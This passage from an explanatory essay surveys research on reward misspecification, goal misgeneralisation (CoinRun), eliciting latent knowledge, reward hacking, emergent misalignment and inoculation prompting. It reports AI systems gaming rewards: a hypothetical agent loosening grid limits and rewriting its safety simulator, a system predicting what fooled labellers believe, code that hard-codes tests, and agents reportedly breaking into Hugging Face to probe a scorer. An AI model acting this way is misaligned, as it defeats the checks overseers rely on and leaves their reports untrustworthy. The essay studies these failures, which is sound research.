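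The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. People generalise much better than that, and trained reward models can generalise to some extent. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward. They argue that this needn't reduce the requirement, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all unattainable. That seems doubtful for large groups. An engineer can usually keep an electricity grid free of blackouts for a year, even though she can't control exactly what the grid's log for that year will contain. If a capable agent can reach some good group in nearly every environment, 1/*p*<sub>att</sub> is close to 1 and most of the requirement disappears.

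The theorem is still a clear statement of how competence can make a bad objective more dangerous. In one of Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a power company's coding agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and then rewrites the simulator. An incompetent agent couldn't do either. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the theorem applies to the usual practice today of stopping training at some point and deploying a system with fixed parameters.

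They also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the designer can supply only a few bits of information, and the agent pays a KL penalty for moving away from the policies that are best without any information. If some of those policies are really better than others, then some proxy within the designer's limit, optimised at the right strength, lets the agent do better than it would with no information. For example, if two policies look equally good beforehand, even a weak hint about which is better improves the average result when the agent slightly favours the policy the hint points to.

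The theorem shows that such a proxy and such a strength exist, but not that the proxy a designer already has will work at any strength, or how to find the right one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could find the peak because they had the gold score at every step.

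## What does a trained system take its reward to stand for?

In the 2022 experiments with a gold reward model, quality eventually fell because the proxy gave inaccurate scores to the answers that optimisation favoured. But a system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is correct in every training case. This can happen when another goal would earn the same reward in all those cases, because the system then has no way to distinguish it from the designer's intended goal using those cases alone.

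If two hypotheses about what earns the reward predict the same rewards in every case, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, as it was for Roxanne and her fuel gauge, so more cases of the same kind don't change the odds. Which goal the system learns then depends on which is easier for it to learn. Researchers call a system's tendency to learn some goals more easily than others its inductive bias.

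### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this situation on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the trained agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

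They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. The designers had specified this agent's reward correctly, and the agent got a low reward by the same measure it had trained on.

*CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the coin mattered little to such an agent. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a program that switched at random between different ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

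Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it lay in a random place, rather than its usual one, in just 2 per cent of the training levels. A small difference in reward was enough to favour this intended goal. An agent that ignored the coin would still have run into it in about half of the levels where it was placed randomly, and so would have lost only about 1 per cent of the available reward.

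The extra levels don't have to cover every possible coin position either. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, even where it had never seen one.

A few unusual cases aren't always enough, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

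Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It learned the wrong goal if the designer wanted it to reach lines, but not if she wanted it to reach yellow things, and her training examples fit both goals.

### The frog and the speck

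A frog snaps at dark, moving specks. In its pond these are nearly always flies, but in a laboratory it will also snap at pellets. Certain cells in its visual system fire when a speck goes by, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this signal stands for flies, food or just specks.

Jerry Fodor argued that asking what a frog's signal evolved to detect can't settle whether it stands for flies or specks. In a pond where all the specks are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at specks eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring, so natural selection favors neither.

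Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal, the tongue and stomach. Their response to it helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing they swallowed was food, so on her account the signal means frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looks instead at the visual system, which produces the signal. It responds to size, darkness and movement, and a fly's nutritional value has no effect on it, so she takes the signal to mean a small, dark, moving thing. On her account the signal is correct about the pellet, even though the pellet doesn't feed the frog.

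Both answers face objections. Millikan's critics point out that a fly helps the frog only if it isn't poisonous, and ask why the signal doesn't then mean "food that isn't poisonous", with a further condition for everything else the frog needs. Neander has to say that a frog with a stomach full of pellets has seen everything correctly, which sounds odd when the point of seeing specks is to eat.

Applied to CoinRun, Millikan's approach suggests that the agent's internal signals were about the coin, since moving right earned a reward only because the coin was there. Neander's approach suggests that they were about whatever the agent responded to, such as the right-hand end of the level. Neander's answer is more useful to a developer because it predicts what the agent will do when the coin moves. Millikan's answer helps explain why that behaviour counts as a failure.

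### Examples that point

Most of what people want can't be found in a program and moved, as the coin could. A daughter wants her father to be well looked after in his nursing home, but she can only give a computer records, photographs and her own ratings, and each of these could look good while he was miserable. Alignment researchers call this the pointers problem, the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want when a system's own model of the world may not contain the same concepts. Solving it wouldn't be enough to make a system safe, because the agent in CoinRun learned something else even though the reward did pick out the coin.

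One way to show a system the intended goal is to give it examples. Suppose an owner trains a household robot with photographs of tidy rooms. The robot may at first conclude that a tidy room is one with a clear floor, and more varied photographs can correct this. But no photograph can rule out "a room that the owner would photograph as an example", because every room shown fits that description. A robot with this goal might push everything behind the sofa, where the owner won't look. A more capable robot is more likely to find this interpretation, which in one respect explains the photographs better, since the owner did choose them.

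To avoid this, the robot would have to treat the owner's choices as a clue to what she meant. A passenger easily makes the same kind of inference when a driver taps the fuel gauge to refer to the fuel in the tank (deferred ostension), because the passenger already knows why people look at fuel gauges.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, described a harder version in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. The system may have information that the camera doesn't show, such as that a thief has taped a picture of the diamond over the lens. The developers want the system to report what it has detected, so they train it to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" and reward it when its answers match those of people who have watched the video.

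The system could earn these rewards by reporting the facts, or by predicting what a person who watched the video would believe. The two methods give different answers only when people are wrong, and in those cases the training favours the second. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a thief has fooled them in 10. A system that reports the facts loses reward on those 10, while a system that predicts people's beliefs loses none.

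This is why the remedy from CoinRun is hard to apply here. The researchers could move the coin because they knew where it was, but developers can't correct the labels for thefts that nobody has noticed. Giving some of the labellers a second camera would rule out a system that predicts the beliefs of someone with one camera, but not one that predicts the beliefs of someone with two.

### Goal, force or evidence?

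What a system learns from its reward also depends on what the reward does during training. Textbooks define an ideal reinforcement learning agent as one that maximises its expected reward over time, so it is natural to think of reward as the goal a trained system pursues. A system that did pursue reward would have a reason to take control of whatever produces it. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

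The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this picture confuses the training procedure with its product. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, after a system takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*, its parameters θ change by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The last factor is the change that would make the action more likely in that situation, and α is a small number that sets the step size. *R* only multiplies the step, so a reward of 10 produces a step ten times as large as a reward of 1, and a reward of zero produces no step. The system doesn't need to receive *R* as an input, and it can keep acting without reward after training. On Turner's view, reward shapes the system, and whether the system also comes to represent reward and pursue it is a separate question.

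One of the CoinRun experiments supports him. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were high near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible there. Langosco and colleagues then gave some levels an end wall that the agent could run through. An agent that sought reward and relied on its critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, where the estimate was highest. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. So it had learned to go right, rather than to pursue reward under a mistaken idea of where reward comes from.

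This was a small network trained only on the game. A language model's training text includes a great deal about how developers train language models, and the model could infer from it how they are likely to score its answers. Turner's argument shows that such a model need not pursue reward, but it leaves open that some models will.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes another view, mainly for people and animals, starting from a puzzle. Whatever plays the role of reward in us should be simple enough for the brain to produce from birth, like the taste of sugar, but it should also be what we are ultimately trying to achieve. If the signal itself is the goal, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it, which most people don't believe. If the goal is something more sophisticated, such as one's children doing well, people must have learned to want it,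 and that learning would already have needed a goal.

His solution is that the signal and the goal are different things. The mind aims at a quantity he calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence about how much of it there is. He illustrates the learning with a standard rule, in which the estimated value *V* of a situation *s* changes by

$$\delta=\big[r+V(s')\big]-V(s),$$

where *r* is the signal and *s′* is the next situation. A mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, which gives a signal of 1. If it expected nothing from the sound and expects nothing more after the cheese, δ is 1, and the value of the sound rises from 0 to 1. For de Font-Reaulx, the signal is evidence that the cheese was good, just as light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. Someone who produces the signal artificially has created something like an optical illusion, and can discount it once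 they know where it came from.

The estimates converge on the truth if the signal is right on average. Random errors cancel out over time, but a constant bias doesn't. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a creature for which healthy eating matters but whose signal tracks sugar. It will keep overestimating the value of cake however much it eats. A reward model that overrates long answers would mislead a chatbot in the same way.

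He suggests that a rational AI agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because it would be deceiving itself about its own goal. That is a good reason to want such agents, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will produce them, because the update rule Turner describes doesn't estimate what the reward is evidence of. Even an ideal agent of this kind would have trouble with the original CoinRun levels, because the points it earned there would be equally good evidence that coins are valuable and that the right-hand end of the level is valuable.

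### Vegetables or ice cream

People's feedback can also reflect something other than what they ultimately want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, she would be happier with a healthier kind of ice cream.

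One might expect little harm from an assistant that gives some credit for the means as well as the end, since it would still be rewarded for doing what a sensible person would do. Marklund and colleagues show that the harm can be as large as possible. In their example there are three states:

- an ordinary state, where each step is worth 0;
- a stepping stone, where each step costs 1;
- a goal, which pays a large reward *M*.

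At each step, an agent trying to leave the ordinary state has a small probability ε of reaching the stepping stone. It can stay there or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the ordinary state. If *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points. Suppose the proxy reward is the same except that it gives 5 points for each step on the stepping stone, as encouragement.

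| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

Staying on the stepping stone forever maximizes the proxy reward but is the worst possible policy under the true reward. With these numbers, any reward above about 1 point for the stepping stone has the same effect, even though reaching the goal is worth 100 points.

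They define the mistake more generally as a mixture. Let *r* be the true reward and *V*\* the value of a state, which counts the rewards it can be expected to lead to. Up to a change of scale, the proxy is

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

where β is the degree to which it confuses means with ends. In the example with 100 points, a β of just over 2 per cent is enough to make the agent stay on the stepping stone. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, the same thing happens in their example if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

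The usual way of learning a reward from people's choices can produce this confusion unintentionally. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they choose the clip with more reward. But people also care about where each clip is leading. If both clips show a single step from the same starting point, they can differ only in how promising the next state looks, so the method has to record this as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of this kind, the learned reward equals *V*\* apart from a constant, so β is 1. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and *V*\*.

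In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top indefinitely. People had approved of climbing the ladder because it led to the key, but the reward model had no information about that purpose.

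Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when people can't often return to a good state but can easily return to a step on the way there. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Early in treatment, a human therapist may ask a patient to put off washing their hands for a minute, and experts who compare transcripts will approve. An AI therapist trained on the experts' choices could keep asking for one-minute delays forever, because a cured patient leaves and the reward stops.

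The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real learned rewards to be exact mixtures of *r* and *V*\*. Rewarding the means isn't always harmful. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, their method adds reward when an agent moves forward and subtracts the same amount when it moves back, so the agent gains nothing by waiting on the ladder.

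A system can also learn to treat means as ends when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key let the agent earn more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

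### When language models hack their rewards

Language models also learn from rewards that can give good and bad behaviour the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because a reward compresses many things people care about, such as truth, tone and safety, into a single number. A program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives the same mark to a careful proof and a lucky guess with invented working. If the guess is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it.

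Reward hacks differ in what the model exploits. It may use surface features such as length or flattery, take shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit a judge's blind spots, or tamper with the tests and tools. A model that learns enough of these tricks may come to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task, and look for ways to satisfy it in new tasks too.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR reported that August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion, although an agent might also study a scorer to find out what its task requires.

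Bad behaviour in one kind of task can spread to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a small set of examples in which users asked for programming help and the answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

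They also trained models on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users said they wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. With this innocent explanation for the code, the models showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour in the standard tests.

In November 2025, Anthropic studied the same problem in the reinforcement learning it uses to produce its own models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's findings. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable greatly reduced the spread of misalignment. A misaligned model still misbehaved in some contexts after the researchers tried to repair it with further training on human feedback.

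### Describing the behaviour differently

Changing the training instructions in this way is called inoculation prompting. A developer who can't remove a bad behaviour from the training examples adds an instruction to behave that way, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the idea with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits and used them in ordinary conversation too. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards replied in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capital letters instead, it replied in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

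The same method worked on the insecure code. With an instruction that described the model as malicious and evil, the trained model still wrote insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. A more specific instruction, that the model's code often has subtle errors, also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that passed the visible test only by hard-coding its answer. Each training prompt asked for such a solution, and they then tested the model without that instruction. After training with two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training solution was a hack. It had presumably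 learned useful things from them, such as how to write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in another programming language, worked much less well.

The method is sensitive to wording. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, and it learned to agree with users. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against this much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The method also seemed to weaken with longer training. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave on request.

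### Is this a kind of pointing?

In these experiments, a sentence changed what the model learned from the same examples. This looks a lot like teaching a word by pointing to an example. Someone who holds up a brown photograph and says "sepia" can add that she means the colour and not the picture. The instruction to speak Spanish seems to work similarly, by marking the Spanish as a response to the request and not a habit to learn.

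If this is right, only instructions that describe the behaviour should work, and the placebo results support that. Tan and colleagues also tried instructions whose meaning the model had just learned. They first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then protected against learning Spanish about as well as naming the language did, but "You are Alice" protected less well against learning to write in capitals.

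But Tan and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that training changes a model less when the model already gives the answer a high probability. In the simplest case, if the model gives an answer probability *p*, the size of the training update towards that answer is proportional to 1 − *p*. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1 to 90 per cent, 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so training does little to make the model answer in Spanish in general. The instruction's meaning matters in this explanation too, but only because it changes the probability of each answer.

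On this explanation, instructions that produce more of the bad behaviour before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. The exception was Qwen 2 on the programming problems, where the instructions worked even though none of them made the model hack before training. It hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, so perhaps they began to affect its expectations only as training went on.

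Another possibility is that the model learns the bad behaviour after all, but only for prompts that resemble the training prompts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation in roughly this way, as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside ordinary use. The experiments of Dubiński and colleagues are the best evidence for it. They returned to the models that had learned from insecure code requested for teaching, and put their test questions in a prompt that also mentioned a class. GPT-4.1 now gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with almost never on the standard questions. (GPT-4o hardly changed.)

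A more striking result came from a set of training examples that leads a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave his name as its own in 31 per cent of answers. Ten models were then trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave his name in at most 1 per cent of answers when the instruction was absent, but in close to 100 per cent when it was present. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, although it means the opposite.

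This is what we would expect if the models had linked the persona to certain words. It is hard to explain if they had understood the instruction as a description of what to ignore. Someone who has learned which colour is sepia doesn't start seeing it everywhere when told that nothing in the room is sepia. But results varied a great deal between models and instructions. With a different instruction, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

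The link to particular words was weaker when a model learned from answers it had written itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. When the instruction was repeated with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had learned from another model's. It gave no misaligned answers when instructed to answer correctly. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

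So the comparison with pointing is partly right. What a model learns from an example depends on how the prompt describes it, including what the description means. But a model can respond to the meaning during training and still react to the wording alone afterwards, which a person who had understood the gesture wouldn't do.

Most of this evidence also comes from models that copied fixed answers and received no reward. The main exceptions are Anthropic's study and work by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, who found that similar changes to prompts can reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Both studies kept the reward the same and changed the instructions. This is good evidence that a reward doesn't by itself determine what a model learns from it, but a model could behave this way without representing the reward, as Turner's account allows.
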